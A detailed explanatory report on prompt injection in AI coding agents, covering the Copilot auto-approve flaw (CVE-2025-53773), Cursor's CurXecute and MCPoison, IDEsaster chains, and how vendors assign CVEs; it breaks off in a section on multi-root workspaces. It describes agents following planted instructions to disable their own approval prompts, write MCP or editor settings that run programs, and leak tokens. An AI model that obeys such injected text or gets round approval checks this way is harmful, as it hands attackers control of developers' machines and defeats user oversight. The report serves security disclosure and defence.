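# Prompt injection in AI coding tools: whether it is a software vulnerability, and how it leads to code execution

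## Coding agents, prompt injection and how software flaws are tracked

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read and edit a software project and run commands in it. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and the agent in GitHub Copilot. Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction even though it comes from someone with no authority to give one. Coding agents process a lot of text written by strangers, such as downloaded code, bug reports and web pages. Because they can also run commands, a sentence planted in that text can lead to code execution, where a program or command chosen by the attacker runs on the victim's machine. Security researchers call this remote code execution when the attacker needs no prior access to the machine.

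When planted text makes a coding agent run an attacker's command, the fault may lie in the model, which failed to distinguish that text from the developer's request, in the product around the model, whose ordinary software carried out the command, or in the developer's decision to trust the project. A vendor that accepts a fault in its product will usually fix it and publish an identifier and a severity score, while a vendor that blames the user's choice may only add a warning to the manual.

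Suppose a developer downloads the code for a recipe website from a stranger's repository and asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The stranger has added a line to the README, the file that introduces the project, telling AI tools to open the computer's calculator before doing anything else. The calculator is harmless and stands in for whatever program a real attacker would choose.

### The agent loop

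*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by one of the engineers behind Codex, describes the cycle at the core of a coding agent. For the recipe website, the cycle runs as follows.

1. The developer types the request to fix the test.
2. The agent builds the prompt, which is everything the model will receive as input. Codex puts in general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may touch, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the developer's request.
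3. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "read this file" or "run this command".
4. The agent checks the tool call against its permission rules. It then goes ahead, refuses, or shows an approval prompt, the dialog in which it asks the user to allow the action.
5. Ordinary software carries out the call.
6. The agent adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which returns the loop to step 3.

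The cycle stops when the model answers without a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls on a single request before that happens.

In *How coding agents work*, the programmer and blogger Willison explains that when a model makes a tool call, it only writes text in an agreed format. The surrounding program extracts the request from that text, executes it and adds the result to the next prompt. The model keeps no memory between prompts, so the program includes the entire conversation in each one. An attacker therefore needs both the model to write an unwanted tool call and the program to carry it out.

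In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, Claude Code is asked to fix failing tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports success. In the recipe project, the line about the calculator would enter when the agent reads the README for background. If the permission check refuses a tool call, Claude Code returns the refusal to the model as the call's result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. This is helpful when the task is legitimate, but it can also lead the agent to try another way of carrying out an injected instruction.

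### Where outsiders' text enters

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists several places besides a README where an attacker can put instructions: code comments, bug reports and proposed changes on GitHub, manifest files that name a project's dependencies, online documentation and search results. An attacker can therefore plant instructions just by posting a bug report or publishing a web page.

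Injected instructions can also arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A project often configures MCP with a file that names programs to start. The agent adds each connected tool's description of what it does to the prompt, so whoever writes the description also writes part of the model's input.

Rules files are a harder case because agents are designed to follow them. They hold standing instructions, such as how to name files or which libraries to prefer, and developers often copy them from public collections. For *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drew their test files from one such collection, which had more than 33,000 stars on GitHub. If a stranger has slipped a command into a rules file, people can reasonably disagree about whether the developer gave that command authority by copying the file.

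All this material reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a language model processes. Codex gives each item in its initial prompt a role, and Bolin lists the roles in descending order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Codex also labels tool results as tool results. A role indicates how much weight the content should have, but the model can still act on text with a low weight. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces the problem to the way generative models "combine the data and instruction channels". Developers can train models to rank their sources of instruction. NIST includes such training among the mitigations, but warns that current mitigations do not give full protection.

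Stricter separation is hard partly because an agent needs to act on what it reads. The recipe website's README might also tell newcomers to install two packages before running the tests, and an agent that ignored this would fail at its task. The useful line and the planted line are in the same file, have the same grammatical form and come from the same stranger. They differ only in purpose, which the model has to infer from the text.

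### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override those of the application's designer. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts the instructions in material the model reads, such as a file or web page. NIST points out that the user is then often the victim. For a coding agent on a developer's own machine, the indirect form is the main concern, because a developer who types a harmful command gains no new access.

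Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named prompt injection after SQL injection, a day after Riley Goodside showed that an instruction inside a text to be translated could make GPT-3 follow it instead of translating. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, identified code repositories as a possible carrier, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the non-profit OWASP ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, as it had in the two earlier versions, though recorded incidents remain relatively few.

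Liu and colleagues use a narrower definition for coding tools. The attacker places a payload in an outside resource, and the attack succeeds if the editor runs unauthorised terminal commands while working on the user's task. It fails if the model ignores the payload or declines to run the command. This definition gives experiments a clear measure, but it is of little use for assessing an agent that writes a dangerous file and runs nothing.

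### Approval prompts, workspace trust and sandboxes

Claude Code enforces its permission rules in software separate from the model, so text in the prompt can influence what the model attempts but can't change the rules. How much protection this gives depends on the settings.

Most agents offer some auto-approve mode, which lets some or all actions run without an approval prompt. Anthropic lists several in Claude Code's *Choose a permission mode*. Manual mode allows only reading without approval. Another mode also allows file edits and common file operations such as moving and copying. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user, and a further mode skips nearly all the checks. Auto mode is now the built-in default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in the terminal and the Visual Studio Code extension, while Enterprise accounts start in Manual. On many developers'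 machines, a request to open the calculator therefore goes first to the classifier rather than to a person.

Microsoft's Visual Studio Code is more cautious by default. According to its *Manage approvals and permissions*, the editor runs common read-only commands without asking but requires approval for risky ones, such as deletions. It has to parse each command to tell the two apart, and disguised commands can get past this check. Microsoft calls automatic approval in the terminal a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Developers who have already approved many commands may also stop reading the prompts.

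A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on what a process can read, write or connect to. It restricts an action once it is running, whereas an approval prompt controls whether the action may start. In Visual Studio Code and Codex, the sandbox covers only some of the agent's tools. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* describes a sandbox that applies to terminal commands and the processes they start, but not to the built-in file tools, which rely on separate permission checks. Bolin notes that Codex sandboxes only its own command-running tool and leaves MCP tools to enforce their own limits.

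Before any of this, many tools ask once whether the user trusts the workspace, the project folder in which the agent is meant to work. Until the user agrees, Visual Studio Code opens the folder in a restricted mode that disables agents. Agreeing enables agents along with features that can run code from the project, including any MCP servers in the project's configuration. Claude Code also has a trust dialog, but it normally asks separately about a project's MCP servers.

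In Visual Studio Code, the developer must have trusted the recipe website's folder before an agent could read its README. A vendor can answer nearly any report of this sort by pointing out that the developer chose to trust the folder, and the dispute is then about what that trust should cover. The answer looks weaker when the text came from outside the folder, such as from a stranger's bug report, because a developer who trusts their own project hasn't agreed to trust that report.

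### Three routes to code execution

In a **direct command** attack, the model reads the planted line and requests a command that opens the calculator. If the agent shows an approval prompt, the developer sees the command and can refuse it. Liu and colleagues assume that developers let the editor run commands without confirmation, as many do for speed. It is hard to identify a broken part of the software here, because the permission check followed its settings and the terminal ran a valid command. The only visible error is that the model followed an instruction from the wrong person.

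**The agent can write a file that another program later acts on.** The stranger's line could instead ask the agent to add an entry to the project's editor settings that starts the calculator whenever someone opens the folder. The agent only edits a text file, but the editor starts the calculator when the developer next opens the project. If there was an approval prompt, it showed an edit to a settings file, and in several auto-approve modes there was no prompt.

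The coding agent Roo Code had a flaw of this kind. Writing for the project, mrubens (2025) explained in *Potential Remote Code Execution via .code-workspace* that Roo Code protected the usual folder of editor settings more strongly than `.code-workspace` files, which can also define tasks. If the user had auto-approved file writes, injected text could lead the agent to write tasks to such a file, and the editor could run them when the user reopened the workspace. Version 3.26.0 fixed the flaw by changing Roo Code, but the model remained just as susceptible to prompt injection. Liu and colleagues cite a similar case in Cursor, CVE-2025-54135, where the file was an MCP configuration and the programs it named would start without the user's approval.

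**A change to the agent's own permissions.** An attacker might use the planted line to make the agent turn off approval prompts in its own settings. Once that edit takes effect, the agent runs the command to open the calculator, and any later command, without asking for approval. This usually begins with a file write too, but the program that acts on the file is the agent itself. Maloyan and Namiot describe this sequence in GitHub Copilot under the identifier CVE-2025-53773. A vendor can prevent it without changing the model. Claude Code, for instance, ignores a project's settings file if the file would start sessions in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission checks, so a downloaded project cannot turn on either mode.

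With the direct command, the obvious places to look for fault are the model and the user's settings. The other two normally also involve something in the product that needs repair, such as an unguarded file or a setting that the agent should not have been able to change. They therefore fit more easily into the software industry's system for tracking flaws.

### CVE, CNA, CWE and CVSS

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of security flaws. Each flaw is identified by a CVE ID, made up of a year and a number, and a published record describes it so that vendors, researchers and customers can be sure they mean the same one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Because the weakness must be in a product,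 anyone who wants a CVE ID for the recipe website case has to show that the weakness belongs to the agent and not merely to the stranger's README.

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation authorised to assign CVE IDs and publish CVE records. Many CNAs are software vendors that cover their own products, but researchers, national response teams and companies that run bug bounty programmes can also be CNAs. The CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an ID, and according to the CVE Program this is often the product's supplier. The company that made a coding agent may therefore be the first to decide whether a reported behaviour is a vulnerability. If a behaviour has no CVE ID, this can mean that there is no flaw or that the vendor did not consider it one.

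The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of types of flaw. A CVE ID identifies a particular flaw in a particular product, while a CWE number identifies the kind of mistake that caused it, so thousands of CVE records can share one CWE number. For the version of the recipe attack that uses the editor settings, one analyst might choose a type for weak protection of a sensitive file and another a type for mishandling untrusted input, depending on where each thinks the fault lies. OWASP (2026) now maps the risks on its language-model list to CWE and other frameworks.

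The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a formula that rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The scorer answers set questions, including whether an attacker can work over a network, how difficult the attack is, whether the victim has to do something, and how badly a successful attack would damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The score gives little indication of how often anyone has exploited the flaw. A flaw can also be rated severe even if it is hard to exploit. The Roo Code advisory is labeled "High", although mrubens describes the attack as one of high complexity.

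## GitHub Copilot: an injected instruction that turned off the approval prompts

On 29 June 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Microsoft that text planted in a software project could make GitHub Copilot turn off its approval prompts and then run a command. Microsoft released a fix that August and gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-53773. Judging by Rehberger's account in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, no single step of the attack is clearly a bug.

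### How Copilot came to approve its own commands

Rehberger noticed that Copilot's agent mode in Visual Studio Code (VS Code) could create and change files in the workspace directly on disk, whereas many other editors first ask the developer to approve a proposed change. Rehberger then looked for files in the project folder that would be dangerous for Copilot to edit. One was the project's settings file, `.vscode/settings.json`. Adding the line `"chat.tools.autoApprove": true` made Copilot approve all its own actions automatically, including terminal commands. The feature was experimental, but it was in the standard version of VS Code and worked on Windows, macOS and Linux.

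On the recipe website from the previous section, the attack would go like this:

1. The developer asks Copilot about the project, and Copilot reads a file that contains the stranger's planted text.
2. The model follows the text and requests an edit that adds the auto-approve line to the settings file. Copilot makes the edit without asking, as it would for any other file in the workspace. If the settings file doesn't exist yet, Copilot creates it.
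3. VS Code picks up the new setting at once.
4. The model requests a terminal command that opens the calculator. The settings now say that no approval is necessary, so Copilot runs it.

Developers want all of this behaviour in other circumstances. An agent that asked about every edit would be tiresome, and teams keep settings inside a project so everyone's editor behaves the same way. Some developers want to skip the prompts, and they expect a setting to take effect as soon as they change it.

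Before the edit in step 2, an attacker who got text in front of the model could make it change files, but a person had to approve each command before it ran. After the edit, the attacker could also make it run commands without approval. Security researchers call this privilege escalation, which means using limited permissions to gain others that nobody granted. Permission to write any file in the workspace in effect included permission to run any command, although VS Code asked for approval only for commands.

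An agent that can edit its own permissions will have this problem whatever model it uses. Rehberger had described the same pattern in another coding agent, Amp, a few days earlier, and thinks designers should easily catch it during threat modeling. VS Code could have blocked the attack by asking the user before every edit, which Rehberger would ideally want, or by ignoring the auto-approve setting when it came from a project's own files, as Claude Code does with comparable settings.

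### More writable files, invisible text and other finders

When Microsoft asked for more information, Rehberger looked again and found more files that Copilot should not have been able to change freely. One was `.vscode/tasks.json`, which defines commands for the editor to run. Copilot could also add a malicious MCP server to the project's configuration or rearrange the editor's interface. Rehberger later pointed out that many developers use several agents on the same project, and that those agents often keep their configuration in the project folder too. Copilot could therefore add a command to another agent's list of commands that need no approval, even if Copilot's own settings were protected.

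In the main demonstration, the planted text was in a source code file, where a developer might notice it. Rehberger also tried invisible text, made of Unicode characters that the model reads but the editor doesn't display as words. This worked several times but was unreliable, unlike the visible text. Models often refused to follow the invisible instructions, and some were not susceptible to them. VS Code also typically shows a warning about such characters.

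Opening a calculator was enough to show that the attack could run code, but Rehberger also had Copilot download malware and connect the machine to a remote server that could control it. Embrace The Red also raises the possibility of a virus. Code running on one developer's machine could plant the same injected text in that developer's other projects, and colleagues who downloaded those projects would pass it on.

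Markus Vervier of the security company Persistent Security found the flaw independently, and the company also reported it to Microsoft in June 2025. Persistent Security's *Wormable Command Execution via Prompt Injection* focuses mainly on the virus idea. In its demonstration, the planted text was in a README, and the developer only had to ask Copilot to review the code. The attack worked with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini, among other models, so it did not depend on one badly trained model. The company also recorded the injected text copying itself from a submodule (a separate project nested inside the main one) into the main project, which is one step of a worm. When it published, the company had promised a full demonstration of self-replicating prompts but had not yet provided one, and it reported no outbreak.

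According to Rehberger, Ari Marzouk seems to have found the flaw in parallel. A few weeks after the report, Microsoft told Rehberger that it was already tracking the issue.

### What the August 2025 fix changed

Microsoft published the CVE record on 12 August 2025. GCVE's public vulnerability database lists the record as *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) and shows that Microsoft reserved the identifier on 9 July, ten days after Rehberger's report. Microsoft classed the flaw as command injection and scored it 7.8. On 13 August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

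In the record, Microsoft lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, with a fix in version 17.14.12. Rehberger and Persistent Security both demonstrated the attack in VS Code, which is a separate program despite the similar name. The record therefore has no version number that VS Code users could check to see whether they needed an update, but Rehberger states that Microsoft's August release fixed the problem.

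The fix in VS Code was an extra approval prompt. Copilot could still edit ordinary project files freely, but it had to ask before changing a sensitive one such as `.vscode/settings.json`. It is less clear when all users received this prompt. *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, a 2025 GitHub post that discusses Rehberger's report, describes it as "coming soon" and available only in Insiders, the early-access version of the editor. The prompt must have reached ordinary users by the autumn, since Microsoft was fixing bypasses of it by then.

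The fix did not change the models. A model that would have requested an edit to the settings file in July could still do so in September, but a person would now see the request. GitHub explained in its post that this was because VS Code works with many models, including ones that run on the developer's own machine, and it called their tendency to confuse instructions with data "something VS Code can't control".

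### GitHub's own attempts to get past the prompts

Michael Stepankin, whom The Stack identifies as a GitHub researcher, wrote that post. He tried to make Copilot do something harmful without any approval prompt, and found several ways to do it.

Two of them leaked a GitHub access token, a credential that lets software act on the user's account. VS Code's tool for fetching web pages skipped approval for trusted sites, but it recognised those sites by matching a pattern in the address, and an attacker could write an address that fit the pattern. Another tool, meant for previewing local websites, opened any outside address without asking. In both cases, the injected text made Copilot read the token from a file and put it into the address of a page on the attacker's site.

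Another attack was similar to Rehberger's. Copilot edited the user's settings, which are stored outside the workspace, and changed the command that starts an MCP server. VS Code reloaded the file, and the calculator opened before Stepankin could review the change. The editor did show the change with buttons to keep or undo it, but VS Code had already saved the file, so "keep" had no effect and "undo" came too late to stop the program from starting. Stepankin traces the problem to this automatic saving, a deliberate choice that lets the agent work through several files in small steps.

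The planted text in these tests mentions 27 and 28 May 2025. If the tests were run on those days, GitHub knew of the problem about a month before Rehberger's report, which might explain why Microsoft was already tracking it.

Stepankin and the VS Code team then changed several defaults. Both web tools now require the user's confirmation before opening a new address, and the user has to accept a dialog before an MCP server starts. GitHub says in one place that the agent can no longer edit files outside the workspace, and in another that it needs the user's confirmation to do so. Users can also choose which tools the model may call.

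Stepankin also found that the results of tool calls could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist, but he could still trick it reliably. VS Code also sets the models to produce their least random output, which helps with coding but means an attack that works once will probably work again.

Stepankin recommends staying in the editor's restricted mode for projects from strangers. For agents that need to run commands freely, Stepankin suggests a container or GitHub Codespaces, which provides a temporary development machine in the cloud.

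### The patch tool that checked the wrong path

After VS Code began asking for approval before editing sensitive files, researchers looked for edits that would not trigger the prompt. On 11 November 2025 Microsoft published two flaws of this kind. GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2025-62453* (2025) describes one that let an attacker bypass the protection by placing a malicious file in a project, if the user then asked Copilot to review that file. VS Code 1.105.0 fixed it. GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2025-62449* (2025) describes the other, a path traversal, in which a specially written file path leads to a location that should be off limits. Version 0.32.5 of the Copilot Chat extension fixed it.

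Much more is public about another bypass, which ahacker1 explains in *RCE in VS Code Copilot Chat*. Hacktron (2026), a company that sells automated security testing, published it on 13 May 2026. The bypass uses the "code with agent mode" button on GitHub issues. When a project's maintainer clicks the button, GitHub opens a codespace and Copilot immediately starts acting on the issue's description, so whoever wrote the issue has written Copilot's instructions. ahacker1 had already found one way to execute code through this button. After VS Code released patches for it, ahacker1 used Hacktron's system to look for a way around them, and it found one.

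The flaw was in the tool that Copilot uses to apply patches. A patch is a block of text that lists changes to files. It can add a file, update a file, or update a file and move it. Before applying a patch, VS Code checked whether any of the file paths in it needed the user's confirmation. The check included the paths of added and updated files but missed the destination of a move, which the code that applied the patch still used. A patch could therefore look like an edit to `README.md`, pass the check, and overwrite a sensitive file.

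ahacker1 calls this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, the standard name for a gap between the moment when software checks something and the moment when it acts. Often such a flaw is a race, in which the attacker has to swap one file for another in the instant between the two. Here the attacker needed no timing at all. Two pieces of code read the same patch differently, and the safety check was the one with the incomplete reading.

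In the demonstration, one patch added a command to the configuration file of Git, the program that tracks a project's versions. Git would run the command when it next contacted its server. Another patch changed a VS Code setting so that the editor would contact the server automatically. When it did, the command sent the codespace's GitHub token to the attacker. ahacker1's account is not quite consistent about whether the user has to approve the settings change. ahacker1 writes that the user would probably approve it because it looks harmless, but also that nothing further is needed after the maintainer's click.

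All of this happened inside a codespace, the kind of isolation GitHub had recommended. The codespace would have kept the attacker off the maintainer's laptop, but it did not protect the token because the token was in the codespace with the agent.

The attack also depended on the model, because Copilot gave the patch tool only to certain models. GPT-4.1 worked best, and GPT-5-mini and Raptor-mini took longer. Claude Haiku had no access to the tool, so it could not make the faulty call. With the issue button, Copilot chose the model automatically. People without a paid Copilot licence had only GPT models by default, while paying users might get a Claude model, in which case the attack failed. ahacker1 therefore describes this version as affecting only users without a paid licence. The failure with Claude models is not evidence that they resist prompt injection, since the attack did not test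 that.

### Which CVE ID covers the bypass

ahacker1 gives no CVE ID, no fixed version and no date for the report to Microsoft. The likeliest match is CVE-2026-21523, which Microsoft published on 10 February 2026. According to GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-21523* (2026), it is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw that attackers reach through prompt injection in Copilot, and Microsoft credits Alexander Tan and an anonymous finder. GitLab's *Ask a hacker* (2024) identifies ahacker1 as Alexander Siyou Tan. Microsoft reserved the identifier on 30 December 2025, as GCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) records, and fixed the flaw in VS Code 1.109.2 and Copilot Chat 0.37.1. If the match is right, the fix was available three months before Hacktron's post.

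The match is good but not certain. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Microsoft GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2026) describes the same identifier quite differently, as a fault in a terminal feature that sends automatic replies and could keep running commands in folders the user had trusted earlier. Microsoft may have put more than one bug under a single identifier. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2026), a later copy of the entry, credits another finder, Oleh Konko, which could mean either that there were several bugs or that several people reported the same one. The February updates also fixed CVE-2026-21518, a flaw in which VS Code did not always require workspace trust before starting MCP servers.

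### What Microsoft treated as the vulnerability

In these cases Microsoft treated the missing or faulty check as the vulnerability and prompt injection as the way an attacker reached it. The advisory for CVE-2026-21523 mentions prompt injection only to explain how an attack would work. Microsoft names the gap between check and use as the weakness, and the remedy is a new version of the editor. Microsoft came closest to blaming the model with CVE-2025-62453, which it classed as improper validation of a generative AI's output, but that fault is still in the software that should have validated the output.

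A year after Rehberger's case, Microsoft was still treating agent actions that users had not approved as vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* describes a flaw, fixed in August 2026, that let injected instructions run commands with no approval prompt. Microsoft's *CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, published the same day, describes a flaw that let an agent write files outside the workspace. The second flaw affected only people who had chosen to have edits approved automatically. Microsoft classed it as missing authorisation and fixed it in version 1.132.1, though it could have argued that these users had accepted the risk. Presumably a user who lets an agent edit a project freely has not agreed to edits elsewhere on the machine.

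The security company Tenable found that a file's name could carry instructions to the model, because Copilot adds the names of a project's files to the prompt. The attack did not work every time, and some of the resulting actions needed the user's approval. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that Microsoft replied on 3 October 2025 that this was not a security vulnerability and that the behaviour fitted the design of workspace trust. The model had made much the same mistake as in Rehberger's attack, but the approval prompts were still working, so Microsoft saw no missing check to repair.

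GitHub is not entirely consistent across the Copilot products about what it treats as a vulnerability. PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI downloads and executes malware* describes a gap in the approval rules of Copilot's separate command-line tool. The gap looks like a missing check, but GitHub called it a known issue that posed no significant risk.

In a December 2025 test described in *RCE via Indirect Prompt Injection in VSCode with Github Copilot*, veganmosfet (2025) asked Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, to download a project and summarise it. When the first approval prompt appeared, the user allowed all commands for the rest of the session, as an impatient developer might. Hidden text in the README then led Copilot to an outside web page, which led it to download and run a script that opened the calculator. The attacker gained the same control over the machine as in Rehberger's demonstration,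 but this time the user, rather than the injected instruction, had turned off the prompts, using a button that worked as Microsoft intended.

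## Cursor and the IDEsaster flaws: files that make an editor start programs

In August 2025, the month Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw, researchers published two flaws in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Both involve the file that configures a developer's MCP servers. Each entry names a program for Cursor to start, so anyone who can change the file can choose what runs on the developer's machine. That December, Ari Marzouk, one of the people who found the Copilot flaw, showed that code editors have long had features that act on many other files in much the same way.

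### CurXecute: a Slack message that started a program

Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, describes CVE-2025-54135, which the security company Aim calls CurXecute. The attack begins in Slack, a workplace chat service. On the recipe website, it would go like this:

1. The developer connects Cursor to Slack through an MCP server so that the agent can read messages.
2. An attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel, with instructions for the agent in it.
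3. The developer asks the agent to summarise recent messages, and the attacker's text reaches the model along with the rest.
4. The model follows the text and requests an edit to the MCP configuration file. The edit adds a "server" that is really the calculator.
5. Cursor saves the edit and immediately starts the calculator.

The attacker needed no access to the project, only the ability to post in the channel. Abu points out that any MCP server that brings in outside text would work, including those for issue trackers, support inboxes and search engines. Cursor presented the edit as a suggestion for the developer to accept or reject, but it had already saved the file, so the program ran even if the developer clicked reject. Michael Stepankin of GitHub found almost the same problem in VS Code.

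The public CVE record, GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), describes a different cause. Cursor's agent could write files in the workspace without approval. It needed approval to edit an existing dotfile (a file, usually for configuration, whose name starts with a dot), but not to create a new one. If the project had no `.cursor/mcp.json`, the agent could create it and get a program to run. Abu's attack changes a file of the same name in the user's home folder, outside the project, and it works because Cursor saved edits before anyone had reviewed them. These look like two faults with the same result. If Cursor had fixed only the one in the record, an approval prompt might still have come too late to stop Abu's attack.

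Aim reported the flaw on 7 July, and Cursor merged a patch the next day. Abu gives the first safe version as 1.3 and GCVE gives it as 1.3.9, so it is safer to rely on the later version. According to Cursor's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, the agent can write the file if an attacker has "chained" the flaw with "a separate prompt injection vulnerability". Cursor thus calls prompt injection a vulnerability, which Microsoft avoided doing in the Copilot cases, but treats it as separate from the flaw it fixed.

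### MCPoison: an approval that outlived the command

The security company Check Point found the other August flaw, CVE-2025-54136, also called MCPoison. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, report that Cursor asked for approval the first time an MCP entry appeared in a project, but afterwards identified the entry only by its name.

An attacker who contributes to the recipe website could add an entry called "recipe-helper" whose command prints a line of text. The developer opens the project, sees a harmless command in the approval prompt and accepts it. The attacker then keeps the name but changes the command to open the calculator. When the developer next downloads the project's changes or reopens Cursor, the calculator starts without a prompt. It starts again every time the developer opens the project, so a real attacker would have lasting access to the machine.

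Ordinary code in Cursor, not a language model, reads the file, finds a familiar name and starts the program. The attack would therefore work on a developer who had never typed a request to the agent, and a model that resisted every prompt injection would not stop it. The attacker needs permission to change the project, or, according to GCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), some way to write files on the victim's machine. A misled agent could in principle write those files, though Cursor should ask the developer before letting it edit an existing dotfile.

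Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, released on 29 July, without mentioning it in the release notes. When Charikov and colleagues tested the new version, any change to an entry, even adding a space, triggered a new approval prompt.

Belt reports in *MCP Config Swap* that two versions of Claude Code had the same weakness, because they also remembered an approved server only by name. Anthropic did not accept this as a vulnerability. It closed the report as "Informative", arguing that someone who can change a project's MCP file already has significant trust within that project, and that a user who trusts a project trusts its files from then on. This argument has some merit, since a malicious contributor could also hide harmful code in the recipe website's tests and wait for the developer to run them. But Claude Code shows the command in a separate prompt for each project server, so a developer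 could reasonably think they had approved that command and not whatever later appeared under the same name.

Other flaws in the handling of MCP files also did not depend on misleading the model, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025) describes one in a test version of Cursor's command-line tool, which started a server listed in a downloaded project without warning. OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025) describes another, in which a specially made installation link could hide the command from the person approving it. OpenAI's Codex had a comparable flaw, CVE-2025-61260, in which its command-line tool ran the commands in a project's MCP entries at startup without asking.

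### IDEsaster and its three-part chain

An integrated development environment (IDE) is a code editor with tools for running, testing and managing a project. Marzouk spent about six months looking for flaws in AI-driven IDEs and the coding assistants that plug into them, and named the results IDEsaster. The Hacker News reports more than 30 flaws, 24 with CVE IDs, in products including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk found attack chains that worked in every AI editor tested. ReversingLabs identifies Marzouk as a senior security researcher at Microsoft, which makes one of the affected products.

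In each chain, an injected instruction misleads the model into using a tool that needs no approval, typically to write a file, and a legitimate feature of the underlying editor then reacts to that file. Many earlier attacks instead relied on part of the agent itself for the last step, such as a faulty tool or Copilot's setting for approving its own actions. Because many AI products are built on the same editor or plug into it, one IDEsaster chain can work against several of them with little change.

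### JSON schemas that leak data

JSON is a text format that developers often use for configuration. A JSON schema describes what a particular kind of JSON file should contain, and Visual Studio Code uses it to suggest values, explain fields and underline mistakes. A file can give its schema's web address in a `$schema` line, and the editor downloads the schema from there.

In the attack, injected text leads the agent to read a sensitive file and then write a JSON file whose schema address is on the attacker's server. The address can include the secret, which the attacker receives when the editor tries to download the schema. None of the attacker's code runs, so this is a data leak rather than code execution. The attack also gets around any rule that the agent must ask before opening a web page, because the editor makes the request.

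When only people wrote JSON files, the feature leaked very little. Developers had no reason to put their own passwords in a schema address. A stranger could publish a project with an address on their own server, but they had to write it before knowing anything about the victim, so they would mostly learn from the request that someone had opened the file. An agent can put the victim's data in the address because it reads the victim's files first.

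Cursor had dealt with this before IDEsaster became public. NVD's *CVE-2025-49150 Detail* (2025) describes the flaw and lists 0.51.0 as the fixed version. Cursor turned schema downloads off by default, which also removed much of the editor's help with everyday files such as `package.json`. In *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user called coding without that help "truly horrible". A Cursor employee suggested turning downloads back on only in trusted projects. The user objected that an agent in such a project could still read files elsewhere on the machine, and the employee agreed that the workaround was not a full security control. VS Code has since added a list of trusted sites for schemas, but Cursor had not adopted it as of June 2026.

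### Settings that name a program

Editors often rely on other programs. For instance, VS Code runs PHP to check PHP code for errors, and finds it at the path set in `php.validate.executablePath`. JetBrains editors have a similar setting for Git. Developers install these programs in different places, and some need a specific version for a project, so it makes sense to let a project's settings include the path.

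An injected instruction can make the agent write malicious code to an executable file and then change the setting to point to that file. The editor then runs the file in place of PHP. Someone watching the agent would see two file edits and no command.

The setting was harmless in a developer's own hands, because someone who can choose which program the editor runs can usually open a terminal and run that program directly. Projects from strangers were always riskier. Visual Studio Code's *April 2021 (version 1.56)* (2021) describes a setting that replaced an existing warning about projects whose settings affected the terminal. Users must turn it on before such project settings apply. Workspace trust now covers the problem more broadly, but, as Datadog Security Labs explain, it withholds features only until the user trusts the folder. It works best when any danger is already in the folder when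 the user decides, but an agent can add a dangerous setting weeks later because of a Slack message.

In Cursor this flaw is CVE-2025-54130. MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* (2025) traces it to the agent's ability to create a new dotfile without approval, the same gap that allowed CurXecute. Cursor gave 1.3.9 as the fixed version for both. They have separate CVE IDs because CurXecute concerns MCP files and this flaw concerns the editor's settings, although a single missing check seems to explain both.

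### Workspaces with several folders

A developer can open several folders together as a multi-root workspace. The recipe website, for example, might keep its pages in one folder and its database code in another. VS Code stores the list of folders in a file ending in `.code-workspace`, which can also hold settings like those in `.vscode/settings.json`. If the developer hasn't saved such a file, the editor automatically creates an untitled one.

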